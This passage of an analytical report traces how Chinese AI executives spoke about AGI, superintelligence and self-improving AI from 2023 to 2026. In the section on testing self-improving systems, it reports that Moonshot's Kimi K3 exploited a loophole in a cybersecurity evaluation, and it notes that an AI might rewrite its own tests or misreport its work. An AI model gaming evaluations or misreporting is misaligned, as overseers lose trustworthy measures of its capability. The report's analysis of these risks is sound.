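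Tencent's other statements were consistent with this. That July, Dowson Tong, the head of its cloud business, recommended industry-specific models in Tencent's *How Advanced AI and Large Industry Models Can Benefit Businesses* (2023). In January 2024 Ma told employees that Tencent would use its Hunyuan model in various settings and would not create a new AI application in the short term. Yicai Global reports that he said Tencent's AI was not at the top but was not too far behind the leaders.

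In November 2023, Robin Li of Baidu complained that Chinese organizations had launched 238 large language models by October, up from 79 in June, yet the public could hardly name a successful application. "We need 1 million AI-native applications, but we don't need 100 big models," he said, according to the South China Morning Post. In May 2024, he told a technology conference in Paris that AGI was more than ten years away and that nobody knew how to reach it. He said American and European companies were trying to build the most powerful model, but "we take more of an application-driven approach" (China Daily, *Baidu CEO talks AI at 2024 VivaTech*, 2024). That July, he urged Chinese developers to compete in applications instead of technology (Liu, *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech*, 2024).

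In Paris, Li said he feared that AI was not improving fast enough, and NBC Bay Area quotes him calling its progress "too slow". On the four questions, his goal was useful products, the danger he saw was delay, he urged a faster pace, and he contrasted China with the West without describing either as a threat.

Li had commercial reasons for this position. Baidu was the first large Chinese technology company to launch a chatbot. By November 2023 the chatbot had 45 million users, and Baidu had started charging 59.9 yuan ($8) a month for the newest version. If other companies built applications instead of training their own models, many would need to rent a model, which Baidu offered. Li claimed in the same speech that Baidu's model handled more requests from software developers than 200 rival models combined. He could still have been right that most of those rivals were a waste of money.

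The shortage of advanced chips made his argument stronger. Li criticized companies and cities for hoarding chips to build models from scratch. Most open Chinese models at the time had 6 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), compared with 175 billion for the model behind ChatGPT. Li thought these models were too small, and trained on too little data, to develop the unexpected skills that had made large models interesting. A company with a few hundred good chips could probably achieve more by adapting someone else's model.

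Chinese start-ups did not raise much money by promising AGI either. ChinaTalk calculated in early 2025 that none of the major ones was worth more than $3.3 billion, when OpenAI was worth $300 billion. The calculation left out DeepSeek, which had no outside investors. One of the start-ups, Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI, had already backed away from building foundation models, the large general models on which companies build applications.

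Regulation and official priorities also favored modest claims. An executive waiting months for a chatbot license had little to gain from telling regulators that later versions would surpass humans. Officials did use the term AGI, but often for smaller projects. The industry ministry made AGI a focus of one funding round, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, and the projects it described aimed for data centers with just 1,024 processors by 2025. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong announced AGI initiatives whose details emphasized healthcare, government services and self-driving cars.

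Companies could therefore say "AGI" in 2023 without offending anyone, provided they tied it to something practical. Li followed the government's preferences, but he also tried to strengthen the ones that suited Baidu. In his November speech, he asked for industrial policies that would encourage companies to build applications.

### The founders who already wanted AGI

High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, managed more than 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) at the end of 2021. In April 2023 it announced on WeChat that it would expand beyond investing and "explore the essence of AGI", according to a Reuters report republished by GDN Online. High-Flyer's managing director, Lu Zhengzhe, said the fund would not use AGI for trading because AGI was "much more useful and valuable" (Xu, 2023, *Chinese Quant Hedge Fund High-Flyer Won't Use AGI to Trade Stocks*).

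In May 2023, Liang explained the decision to the Chinese business publication 暗涌Waves ("DarkWaves"). In its article *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he says that High-Flyer had tried many fields before succeeding in finance, and that AGI was probably one of the hardest things it could attempt next. He had set up DeepSeek as a separate company because the models had nothing directly to do with finance. High-Flyer's announcement had quoted advice attributed to the film director François Truffaut to be insanely ambitious and insanely sincere.

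When the same publication interviewed Liang again in July 2024, he said, "Our goal is still to go for AGI," which Reuters' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* (2025) repeats. He told the interviewer, Lily Yu, why he thought Chinese companies settled for copying and commercializing other people's inventions, and said he hoped DeepSeek would encourage more original research throughout the economy. Tech Buzz China's *LIANG Wenfeng (梁文锋)* (2026) quotes him as saying in the interview that "China's AI can't stay in the follower's position forever."

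That remark is a mild version of the race theme. Liang was embarrassed that his own country kept copying, while Altman, in his *Washington Post* article of the same month, worried that the wrong country might win.

Liang's statements are unusually good evidence of what he believed, because he had less to gain from them than most executives do. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which introduces a translation of the July 2024 interview, says that High-Flyer provided all of DeepSeek's funding and that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money. DeepSeek put basic technology ahead of commercial products, gave its models away and charged so little for using them that it started a price war. The claim that AGI is mainly a fundraising term in China therefore doesn't apply to DeepSeek in these years. The goal did help with recruitment, since Liang said that the world's hardest problems attracted the best people.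 But recruits who joined for that reason would presumably have noticed if DeepSeek were working on something else.

The other start-ups did need investors, and the record of what they said is less precise. ChinaTalk's early 2025 collection of quotations includes Tang saying that Zhipu was researching "superintelligence and superalignment". OpenAI had popularized "superalignment" in 2023 as a term for the problem of keeping AI much smarter than people under human control. ChinaTalk does not date Tang's remark, but if he made it before R1, Wu's speech of September 2025 was the first of its kind only among large companies. The evidence for MiniMax is especially thin. It includes Yan's comparison of the road to AGI to the Long March, the year-long retreat that became the Communist Party's founding legend, but ChinaTalk does not date that remark either.

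Alibaba Cloud's *Main Forum* (2024), the program for its Apsara Conference in September 2024, provides better-dated evidence. It lists a ten-minute keynote by Wu, followed immediately by a 45-minute panel called "The Road to AGI", whose speakers included Zhang of Zhipu and Yang of Moonshot. The panel took place four months before R1, in front of thousands of customers, and the city's mayor gave opening remarks earlier in the program. Alibaba had also invested in both companies, including about $1 billion in Moonshot. It was funding companies that pursued AGI, and hosting a discussion of it, before it announced the same goal for itself.

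A vice-president of Ant Group, a large financial company affiliated with Alibaba, also spoke of AGI. Introducing a new product in July 2024, Xu Peng called models that learn directly from sound, images and text the "right path" to AGI, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Multimodal LLMs pursuing AGI now* (2024). His remark was about a research method and committed the company to very little.

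Not all of these founders learned the idea in Silicon Valley. ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* notes that Yang earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and worked at Google Brain and Meta AI. He could have picked up the ambition there. Liang studied at Zhejiang University and never worked for an American laboratory. Both had certainly read American research, but Liang's goal dates from the early months of the ChatGPT boom, when American leaders were warning about extinction, and his reasons were curiosity and national pride.

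### What R1 changed

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before answering. DeepSeek made it by further training its general-purpose model V3, largely with reinforcement learning. The model attempted many problems whose answers a computer could check, mostly in mathematics and programming, and the training reinforced whatever had led to correct answers. OpenAI had introduced a reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but kept the details secret. DeepSeek published its method, reported results close to those of o1 and let anyone download R1 for free.

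R1 showed that a Chinese laboratory with limited chips could come close to the American frontier within months, so executives at other Chinese companies were less likely to look foolish if they named AGI as a goal. It also renewed investors' interest in Chinese AI and led the government to publicly embrace a private technology company. Liang met Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and Xi in February. Jack Ma also attended the February meeting, more than four years after his speech prompted a regulatory crackdown on his companies.

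ChinaTalk's skeptic interprets these meetings as a sign that the campaign against technology companies was over, but not that Beijing wanted AGI. On this reading, executives could be ambitious again but had not been told what to pursue. Hardware makers such as Huawei and BYD had the best seats. Liang and the premier reportedly discussed the government's annual work report, and its final text promised to apply large models widely and support AI-enabled phones and computers.

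R1 gave some executives a reason to announce larger goals, but it also made the application-first position more attractive. A company that could download an excellent model for free had less reason to compete by training its own. Within weeks, Chinese manufacturers and internet companies were adding DeepSeek to products from WeChat to air conditioners. Pony Ma said Tencent had decided after "careful consideration" to rely on both its own models and open-source ones, Fortune reported in March 2025.

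Baidu was in the most awkward position, since it had led the Chinese market and now faced a free competitor. Lim (2025) lists it among the companies that R1 forced to rethink their path in AI. Robin Li nevertheless stood by his earlier view in April 2025. "Without applications, models and chips — no matter how advanced — are essentially meaningless," he told developers in Wuhan, according to Zhang (2025), in *Without Applications, AI Models and Chips Like DeepSeek are Essentially Meaningless*.

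### Alibaba's earnings call

Alibaba announced its new goal on February 20, 2025, a month after R1 and three days after the meeting with Xi. In his prepared remarks to investors, which the company published as Alizila's *AliViews*, Wu mentioned AI more than 20 times but never mentioned AGI. He promised that Alibaba would spend more on computing infrastructure in the next three years than it had in the previous ten.

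Then a Citigroup analyst asked what all this would cost and how it would affect profits. Wu began with Alibaba's overall view of AI, telling her, "Our first and foremost goal is to pursue AGI" (Fortune, 2025). The remark was deliberate, since Alibaba (2025) also included it in its own summary of the results that day.

Wu justified the goal by arguing that every current use of AI, such as search or writing, exists because developers kept extending "the boundaries of intelligence", a phrase that PYMNTS's *Alibaba Ramps Up AI Spending in Pursuit of AGI* also quotes. Extending them further, he argued, would create more uses. Robin Li would have agreed that the uses were what mattered, but he and Wu disagreed about whether better models or better products were the quickest way to get them.

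His other argument concerned the size of the market, which he based on the world's wages. In the transcript of Alibaba's call, Wu defines AGI as AI that can do 80 percent of what people can do. He says pay for mental and physical work makes up about half of the world's economic output, and that AGI could influence or even replace that half. This estimate is rather loose, because AI that did 80 percent of paid work would replace wages worth about 40 percent of world output, not 50. The companies that supplied it would also collect much less than that, because competition would push down the price of the work. Wu did not discuss what would happen to the people who now earn those wages.

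The next analyst, from JPMorgan, asked whether DeepSeek's free model meant that nobody could make money from models any more, only from the computing power to run them. Wu mostly agreed. He said the differences between rival models, including open and closed ones, were narrowing and all of them would need to run on a cloud, so the clearest way for Alibaba to earn money was to rent out computers. He compared AI to electricity and Alibaba's cloud to the power grid.

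Alibaba soon said it would spend 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) under its three-year plan. Wu had told the analysts that he expected to spend roughly the same amount each year, which works out to about 32 billion yuan a quarter. Alibaba's capital spending had already almost doubled to about 31 billion yuan in the last quarter of 2024, before R1 came out, so the plan roughly extended that rate for three years. A single quarter can be misleading, but Alibaba seems to have decided to spend before R1 and talked about AGI afterward.

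R1 therefore explains Alibaba's statements better than its actions. OODA Loop, a technology newsletter, also linked Wu's choice of words to the excitement about DeepSeek. Shareholders liked what Wu said, and Alibaba's stock rose as much as 11 percent in New York that day, although the company had also reported its best sales in some time.

### Wu's speeches of 2024 and 2025

Wu's speeches at the Apsara Conference on September 19, 2024, and September 24, 2025, allow a fairly clean comparison of before and after R1, because the occasion and audience were the same. Alibaba published the first in English as Alizila's *AliViews* (2024), and Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) contains a full translation of the second.

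In 2024 Wu said that the world was in the early stages of an "AGI transformation". He said that to reach "true AGI", the next models would need broader knowledge and more complex reasoning, and that a company would have to spend billions or tens of billions of dollars to stay competitive. After that he hardly mentioned AGI. His main prediction was that generative AI would "eventually control the digital world" and then change the physical one. An American safety researcher would have meant this as a warning, but Wu was describing a business opportunity larger than the mobile internet. He predicted that factories would be full of robots making other robots, and that each urban family might soon own two or three robots.

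A year later he said that AGI now appeared inevitable but was "not the end of AI's journey", because it would lead to superintelligence that would improve itself. He said AGI would free people from 80 percent of routine work. Superintelligence would supply super-scientists who could cure diseases, invent materials, deal with climate change and perhaps make interstellar travel possible. He divided the route to superintelligence into three stages.

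1. **Learning from humans.** The internet turned most human knowledge into digital text. Models trained on that text learned to converse, answer questions and reason through several steps, until they approached the best human performance in subjects such as competition mathematics.
2. **Assisting humans.** A person sets the goal, and the AI breaks it into smaller tasks and carries them out with software tools or physical devices. Wu said this was the present stage. He thought programming was the critical skill, because an AI that can write and test its own code can build whatever tool a long task requires.
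3. **Surpassing humans.** The AI gets direct access to data from the physical world and learns by itself. It builds its own training infrastructure and improves its own design, and each interaction adjusts it a little. Repeated often enough, this produces an early form of superintelligence.

To explain why the data matters, Wu described a car company planning next year's model. Its managers rely on customer surveys and long meetings. An AI that sees only the surveys can't do much better than the managers, but one with all the data from the cars themselves could design a far better car. He thought people's summaries of the world limit what AI can learn, much as engineers' rules limited self-driving cars until the cars learned from raw sensor data instead.

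The third stage, which Wu called "self-iteration", is recursive self-improvement. His version depends heavily on contact with the physical world, whereas American accounts usually begin with AI that does AI research in a laboratory. Wu's version includes such research too, because he expected AI to upgrade the architecture of its own models. Once AI passed this point, which he called a singularity, he expected technological progress to speed up beyond anything people could imagine.

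The rest of the speech was about Alibaba. Large models would become the operating system of the future, and Alibaba would give its Qwen models away to make them the Android of the AI era. A "super AI cloud" would be the new computer, and only five or six companies worldwide would be able to run one. Alibaba would carry out its 380 billion yuan plan and then spend more. By 2032 its data centers would use ten times as much energy as in 2022.

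| Question | September 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What goal? | AI that takes over the digital world and changes the physical one, with "true AGI" further off | Superintelligence, with AGI as a step toward it |
| What danger? | Missing a great opportunity by hesitating | None |
| What rival? | None | No country, though only five or six cloud platforms may survive |
| What pace? | Fast, with investment of "unprecedented intensity" | Faster, with more spending than Alibaba had already promised |

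Only Wu's goal changed much. In both years he wanted to go faster and didn't mention danger or foreign rivals. In 2025 he did ask how people would coexist with an intelligence greater than their own. "We are optimistic about the future," he answered, then described programmers who give an instruction in the evening and find a finished system in the morning. He said each person might one day have the equivalent of 100 powerful chips working for them around the clock.

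Wu did not mention loss of control, misuse, or who would check a system that redesigns itself. In his second stage people set the goals, but he gave them no such role in the third. In 2026, Amodei would propose interrupting this self-redesign with a waiting period after each new model. Wu also promised models that keep updating themselves on all kinds of devices, but he did not discuss the risks of letting anyone download them.

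Altman and Zuckerberg were also optimistic in their summer 2025 essays, but both briefly mentioned safety. Wu adopted their hopes for superintelligence but left out the safety concerns.

He may still have seen dangers in AI. He was opening a trade show, where few executives dwell on how their products might fail, and a Chinese executive who warns of uncontrollable AI may invite questions from regulators about his own. Jack Ma came closer to discussing the dangers in April 2025, in a rare appearance before Alibaba's staff. Fortune reported that he considered technologists responsible for ensuring that AI understands and supports humankind. He also said that Alibaba was not trying to make machines more like people, which is hard to reconcile with the primary objective its chief executive had just set, human-level AI.

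### The case that Wu was selling cloud computing

Everything Wu predicted in September 2025 would require a great deal of computing power, which Alibaba sells. If each person has dozens of AI agents working day and night, someone must run them, and if only five or six companies can, customers should choose one of those companies now. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares had risen 6.3 percent by late that morning and were up more than 9 percent at their peak, their highest level since 2021, according to *Alibaba Ramps Up AI Investment, Sees AGI as Starting Point* (Zhang, 2025).

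The numbers in the speech don't depend on superintelligence either. Ten times as much energy over ten years means growth of about 26 percent a year. Alibaba Cloud's revenue happened to be growing at the same rate at the time, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025). Computing would grow faster than energy because chips become more efficient, but a cloud company that expected only ordinary AI products to sell well might still make much the same forecast.

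But Wu didn't need to promise superintelligence to sell cloud computing. He had already given the same customers a good reason to buy in 2024, when he told them that demand was exceeding Alibaba's capacity and that they would miss out if they hesitated. Promising a machine that surpasses humanity carried some political risk for a company that had spent years avoiding attention. A self-interested executive might still have taken that risk, because by September 2025 investors were rewarding American companies for similar promises.

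On November 7, 2025, Wu spoke to a different audience at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, which the Chinese government organizes. *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (Zhang, 2025) includes a transcript. Wu described the same three stages, but he began by praising the government's AI+ plan and said its goals for 2035 were within reach. He also talked about helping old people, children and people with disabilities. He said that AI surpassing humans "remains far in the future", although six weeks earlier he had told Alibaba's customers that the path to superintelligence was "becoming clearer before our eyes".

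The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a goal can be clear and still distant. But the strategic-speech reading predicts this change of emphasis, with superintelligence made to sound closer to people who buy computing power or shares and further away to officials. Wu still mentioned superintelligence in Wuzhen, though, when he could easily have discussed only the AI+ plan. He probably does hold the goal and adjusts how near he makes it sound. His speech is decent evidence that Alibaba's leadership takes superintelligence seriously, but poor evidence of when they expect it.

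### Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance

ByteDance turned toward AGI with less publicity. In late January 2025, the Chinese press reported that the company had created a unit called Seed Edge for long-term research toward AGI. Its researchers were to pursue uncertain ideas over longer periods than colleagues who worked on products. The reports appeared within days of R1's release, but ByteDance had probably decided on the unit beforehand, since planning one usually takes longer than that. According to KrASIA, ByteDance prefers to perfect closed models before releasing any openly, which may help explain why it had less need than Alibaba to win over outside developers with a grand vision.

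Tencent increased its spending after R1 without adopting AGI as a goal. In March 2025 it planned more than $10 billion in capital investment for the year, including AI infrastructure, and it continued to apply AI to its existing businesses first. In January 2026, Tencent Cloud (2026) quoted Tong as saying that people tend to imagine AI as "one big super system" called AGI, but that there are many kinds of models for different purposes. Robin Li still put applications ahead of chips and models in an interview with Campbell (2026).

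The start-ups changed their stated goals least, because they had already said they were pursuing AGI. Liang announced that goal in 2023, and R1 later gave him a worldwide audience for it. According to leaked minutes from 2026, discussed in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he still regarded AGI as the only problem worth solving.

Of the three older companies that best test whether Chinese and American leaders are converging, only Alibaba had clearly changed its stated goal by the end of 2025. It also had the most to gain, because it held 35.8 percent of China's market for AI cloud services in the first half of that year, more than the next three companies combined, and so stood to profit from anyone's pursuit of AGI. Tencent earned most of its money from games, advertising and payments, and could benefit from better AI without promising its shareholders superintelligence.

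## What Chinese company leaders said in 2026: catching up and self-improving AI

In September 2025 Wu told Alibaba's customers that AGI appeared inevitable and that superintelligence would follow. Four months later, prominent Chinese developers met in Beijing, and several of them doubted that a Chinese company would get there first, but they did not lower their goals. During 2026, people at Zhipu, MiniMax and Xiaomi described self-improving AI as a practical project, and Zhipu told investors it would spend money on it. Few company leaders said what could go wrong. Tang, who was among the most committed to building such a system, gave the clearest warning.

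### A cautious meeting in Beijing

Zhipu co-hosted the AGI-Next summit on January 10. It and MiniMax had just raised more than $1 billion between them in Hong Kong, and MiniMax's shares had doubled on their first day of trading, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. DeepSeek did not attend the summit, apparently because it was finishing a new model.

Tang told the audience that some people believed China's models had overtaken America's, but that "our gap might still be widening". He said Chinese developers were playing in open source to make themselves feel good. Most of the best American models are closed, so China's strong position among open models is weak evidence that it is ahead overall.

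He was just as frank about his own company. He thought Zhipu's GLM 4.5 model, released in July 2025, was briefly the best in China at combining reasoning, programming and work as an agent. Then users asked it to write a playable version of the game Plants vs. Zombies from a single instruction, and the result was full of bugs. Zhipu's researchers responded by collecting many real programming environments for the model to train in.

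The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked the panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang (Justin Lin) of Alibaba called this "a dangerous question". When pressed for a number, he said 20 percent and added that even this was very optimistic. The Decoder reported his estimate as less than 20 percent, but ChinaTalk's translation of the transcript gives 20 percent.

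Lin's main reason was computing power. He estimated that American companies had 10 to 100 times as much, and he saw them putting a huge share of it into research on the next generation of models. At Alibaba, serving existing customers took most of the computing power. The gap in computing power for research could therefore be larger than the gap in total computing power. As a hypothetical example, an American laboratory might have ten times as much computing power as a Chinese one and spend half of it on research, while the Chinese laboratory can spare only a tenth. The American researchers would then have 50 times as much for experiments.

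Lin saw some hope in the chip shortage because it forces companies to use their chips more cleverly. One way is to design models and chips together, which he said Alibaba had missed a chance to do. In 2021 its chip team asked him whether AI models would still be Transformers (the neural network design behind today's language models) in three years, the time it took to produce a new chip. He replied that he didn't know whether he would still be at Alibaba by then. In 2026 he regretted not having pushed the chip team harder, since he was still at Alibaba and its models were still Transformers.

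Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought the odds of a Chinese company leading were "quite high". The Decoder reported that he considered three to five years a realistic time for China to catch up, but in ChinaTalk's abridged translation, only the moderator mentions that period, in a question. To succeed, he said, China would need its own lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and better software to go with the chips. Its AI companies would also need more business customers willing to pay, at home or abroad.

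Yao worried most about a reluctance to take risks. He said Chinese teams were confident they could reproduce pretraining within months because others had shown that it worked, but were less willing to study long-term memory because nobody knew whether it could be solved. When Li asked which company was most likely to lead the next big change in method, Yao named OpenAI, his former employer. He thought a Chinese company could still lead by improving on what an American laboratory had done first, but he considered China's ability to start something new the central unsolved problem.

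American executives say they are ahead but tend to emphasize how easily they could lose the lead. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that the lead was narrow, and in November 2026 Amodei said it was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. At AGI-Next, Lin and Tang emphasized how hard it would be for Chinese companies to take the lead. Both descriptions could be accurate, because Amodei was measuring time and Lin was mostly measuring computing power. A company with a tenth of the chips can be only months behind if its engineers use them well. In September, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, similarly said that American companies were several months ahead, and that Chinese researchers were very good at getting results from scarce hardware but still felt the shortage.

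Each description also suits the people giving it. People in Washington can cite a narrow lead to argue for tighter export controls or lighter regulation, and people in Beijing can cite a wide gap to ask for more money and chips. Li ended the panel by calling for more of both, and Tang suggested that the government could help researchers like Lin spend less time on deliveries and more on innovation. Still, Tang had something to lose by saying the gap might be growing, because investors had only just bought shares in his company.

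### Self-improvement as ordinary engineering

Jack Good, a British mathematician, coined the term "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s for what would happen if a machine could keep improving itself without human help. Yao expected gradual change rather than a sudden leap. He told AGI-Next that everyone in Silicon Valley was talking about "autonomous learning", that they all defined it differently, and that it was already happening. His three examples were all American. He said that ChatGPT was learning from its users how people like to converse, that the programming company Cursor was retraining its models every few hours on new user data, and that Claude had written 95 percent of the code for the Claude project.

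Yao also asked how anyone would recognize a breakthrough. The improvement was easy to see when reasoning models arrived because their scores on mathematics problems jumped. He wondered what task would convince people if a company announced in 2027 that its system could teach itself. He suggested that it might be making a lot of money by trading or solving a scientific problem that human researchers could not, but he did not choose between them.

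The Chinese speakers disagreed about how fast this would go. Lin thought progress had always been linear and only felt explosive to the public. He thought even ChatGPT had seemed like steady progress to people building large models. Tang was sure that 2026 would bring a major new method. He thought another large increase in training data could be very expensive and achieve little, and argued that this kind of inefficiency leads people to invent things. He also noted that Chinese universities, which until recently had almost no chips for this work, were catching up with industry and could contribute ideas.

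Luo Fuli leads the development of the MiMo models at Xiaomi, which mainly makes phones and electric cars. In March, she told the Zhongguancun Forum, a major state-backed event in Beijing, that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. She saw an "implementable and actionable path" to it, as Chow reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026). Her audience included senior policymakers and investors. On the strategic-speech reading, a Chinese speaker should become more modest about AI in front of officials, as Wu did in Wuzhen. Luo did not, perhaps because officials could take "self-evolution" as a promise of better technology.

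Researchers at MiniMax used the same word in "Early Echoes of Self-Evolution", an article about their MiniMax 2.7 model. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, a republished South China Morning Post report, they claimed that the model could update its memory and build complex skills while running reinforcement-learning experiments, and that the experience fed back into its learning. This goes further than MiniMax's claim that AI writes 80 percent of its new code, because AI can speed up development by writing code without learning from it.

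How much further is hard to tell. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper about robots, points out that researchers now also use "recursive self-improvement" for systems that change the model's instructions, tools or stored memories but never the model itself. In a system called AIDE², for example, an outer agent rewrites the software around an inner research agent and keeps the changes that still help on held-out tests. This can be very useful, but it is easier than building a better model. MiniMax's claims about memory and skills sound like this easier kind of improvement, while its claim about experience feeding back into learning may be closer to improving the model itself.

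Zhipu made the most concrete financial commitment. On September 13 it said it would spend about 60 percent of the net proceeds from its latest $5 billion fundraising, or almost $3 billion, on its next generation of GLM models and a "fully self-training system". By Transformer's count, that is more than the company had raised in all its earlier rounds and its stock-market listing combined. A listed company that tells investors how it will spend their money is easier to hold to account than an executive giving a speech. But Zhipu did not say how much would go to the self-training system, and any AI company would spend heavily on its next models.

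In an essay published one day before Zhipu's announcement, Amodei called for slower AI development, partly because AI was already helping to build its successors. Zhipu had surely planned its fundraising before then, so the announcement is weak evidence of its view of the essay.

DeepSeek developed a "harness" in August, according to CNA. A harness is software that surrounds a model and lets it carry out long tasks, run code and operate other programs. An AI that does its own research would need something like it, but so would an AI that books flights, so the harness alone does not show that DeepSeek is trying to automate AI research.

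Whether self-improvement is gradual matters a great deal to Chinese companies. Yao's hope that China can lead depends on copying each advance quickly and then improving on it. A follower has time to do this if AI research speeds up gradually, but the same delay leaves it further behind if the leader's AI suddenly makes the leader's research much faster. When progress doubles in speed, a six-month delay equals what used to be a year's worth of progress. Chow describes the common belief that the first company or country to achieve recursive self-improvement would leave its competitors far behind. Someone who shares that belief and accepts Lin's figures for computing power has reason to worry about China's chances.

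### The last AI built by humans

On September 10, a group of researchers posted a preprint, *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which describes five stages on the way to fully self-improving AI. The group, whose first author is Y. Duan, includes researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. CNA gives September 17 as the publication date, but Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* dates the upload to September 10. The paper had reached its third version by September 22, and it had not been peer reviewed when Live Science wrote about it.

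The paper shows that people at ByteDance were working openly on the subject with colleagues from a leading university and a state-backed laboratory. ByteDance's chief executive did not write it, so it is not a statement of company policy.

Duan and colleagues require more of self-improvement than a chatbot correcting its own answer. An improvement has to last beyond a single task, and successor systems have to inherit it. In their scheme, people hand over one kind of decision after another. Imagine, for example, a programming model that is bad at working with databases:

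1. The AI carries out an improvement procedure that engineers designed. They decide that the model needs more database exercises, and it works through them.
2. The AI chooses how to improve. It might compare extra exercises with a different way of rewarding correct answers, and pick the one that works better.
3. The AI decides what new information or experience it needs. It discovers that it fails mainly on old databases and sets some up to practice on.
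4. The AI keeps adapting after its release. When customers move to new database software, it learns to use that software without waiting for its makers to retrain it.
5. The AI improves the methods of improvement. It finds a better way of detecting its own weaknesses, and its successors start with that method and refine it further.

A system can reach the lower stages without being extraordinary. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* places its robot system at the first three stages, even though the system leaves its underlying AI model unchanged. The paper does not claim the fifth stage. Another system, A-Evolve-Training, spent four rounds trying different techniques for training a 30-billion-parameter language model, using the results of each round to plan its next experiments. It seems to fit the second stage, and it improved the model's test scores only modestly.

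The argument for building such systems is mostly economic. Duan and colleagues expect automated research to shorten development and reduce the labor and computing power needed for a new model, which would give a developer an advantage over its competitors. They also acknowledge that the research could itself use enormous computing power and need people to check that each change was a real improvement. If finding and testing an improvement takes more resources than the improvement is worth, the process is pointless. This is a difficulty for Chinese laboratories because self-improvement could eventually save scarce computing power but would use a lot of it first.

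Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, thinks the grander versions of the idea are nonsense. He told Live Science that computer systems had been refining themselves through feedback for decades. To improve itself recursively, he argued, an AI would also have to enhance its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. This is a good objection to the fifth stage if that stage means working without any people. It applies less to MiniMax or Zhipu, which could gain a lot from automating part of the work even if people still did the rest.

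CNA reports that the researchers wanted strict safeguards, including verified environments for testing each update before anyone used it. Its summary doesn't mention outside evaluators or a compulsory waiting period like those Amodei proposed. The main safeguard is a good test, but a self-improving AI might learn to score better by exploiting a weakness in the test instead of becoming more capable, much as Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole during its cybersecurity evaluation.

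Testing has limits even without cheating. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), a theoretical paper that cites Duan and colleagues, notes that passing a finite set of tests shows only that a program passes those tests. A checker can also be consistent but wrong, since it may accept the same false answer every time. The problem grows at the fifth stage, where the AI may also rewrite the tests, because a high score on a test it designed itself would not be very reassuring.

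Duan and colleagues gave no date for reaching any of this. They expected software engineering to have the clearest path, because a computer can test whether a program works, and robotics and scientific discovery to be harder. Kayla Blomquist, an Oxford researcher who co-founded the Oxford China Policy Lab, told Live Science that the paper described a gradual handover of responsibility, so there might never be an obvious last model built by humans. If she is right, the paper's title is misleading, and a company could pass from one stage to the next without anyone announcing it.

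### Who names a danger

The fullest discussion of danger at AGI-Next came in the closing speech by Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua professor. He said that people want AI to take on ever more complex tasks but fear that it will surpass them and become a new kind of being with its own demands. He said they fear conscious machines most of all. He told the company leaders that they might not need to think that far ahead, but they did have to consider alignment and governance.

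Zhang doubted that developers should simply align AI with human beings, who are often greedy and deceptive. He also thought governing the people who build and use AI was more important than governing the machines. His emphasis differed from that of the American executives who warned later in the year about losing control of the systems.

The company speakers said less about danger:

| Speaker | Company | Danger from AI named in 2026 |
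|---|---|---|
| Tang Jie | Zhipu | New risks for human oversight, by November |
| Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek | "Untrustworthy" behavior by AI agents |
| Yang Zhilin | Moonshot | None at AGI-Next, where he warned against letting fear stop progress |
| Yao Shunyu | Tencent | None at AGI-Next |
| Lin Junyang | Alibaba | None at AGI-Next |
| Luo Fuli | Xiaomi | None in her reported remarks at the Zhongguancun Forum |

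ChinaTalk cut the AGI-Next transcript to about half its length, so Yang, Yao or Lin may have mentioned a danger in the part it left out. The moderator also asked mainly about products, methods and competition. But when Yao and Lin listed obstacles, they talked about chips, customers and attitudes to risk, and neither suggested that safety might be a reason to go slowly.

Yang came closest to discussing the case for stopping, and he rejected it. He quoted a conversation with Kimi, his company's chatbot, about why people should continue to develop AGI. The answer was that giving it up would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilization, and that people should not let fear stop progress. Robin Li had made a similar point in 2024, when he feared that AI was improving too slowly. Both were concerned that people would miss out on great benefits.

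Liang's warning about untrustworthy agents is narrower than an extinction warning, since an agent can be untrustworthy because it misreports its work or deletes the wrong file. But the warning appeared in a technical paper under his own name, which makes it better evidence than most of what people report about him. The leaked 2026 minutes, in which he still calls AGI the only problem worth solving, should count as unverified. The remark matches what he said in 2023 and 2024, which makes it plausible but would also have made it easy to invent. By then the state had also become a part-owner of DeepSeek, so he had more people to please.

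Tang's message changed the most during the year. In January he wanted to teach machines to criticize themselves and learn continuously, and he thought machine self-awareness was possible and worth exploring. In July he promised his employees billions of dollars for understanding how AI makes decisions. By November he was warning about human oversight, though he had not given up on self-improvement.

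Zhipu's September plan left about $2 billion of the new money for everything other than the next models and the self-training system. If the billions Tang promised in July were to come from this fundraising, they would use up all of that $2 billion, unless Zhipu counted the research as part of developing its models or planned to spread it over many years.

Tang's behavior roughly fits the different-stages reading, since he began to warn as his company's systems approached the American ones. But he had also heard the Americans by then. In June, a month before he spoke to his employees, Anthropic published its essay on AI building itself, and Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace two months before his November remarks. His fears could have come from Zhipu's own models, from reading about Claude, or from both. Unlike Amodei, he did not propose slowing down in any of these reported remarks.

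## Whether the shared words mean the same thing

By late 2026, company leaders in both countries were talking about AGI, superintelligence and AI that improves itself. These shared words reflect only partial agreement. Leaders in both countries tend to describe AGI as AI that can do most human work, but they differ more about what such a system would do next and whether people could still control it.

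### The Chinese term

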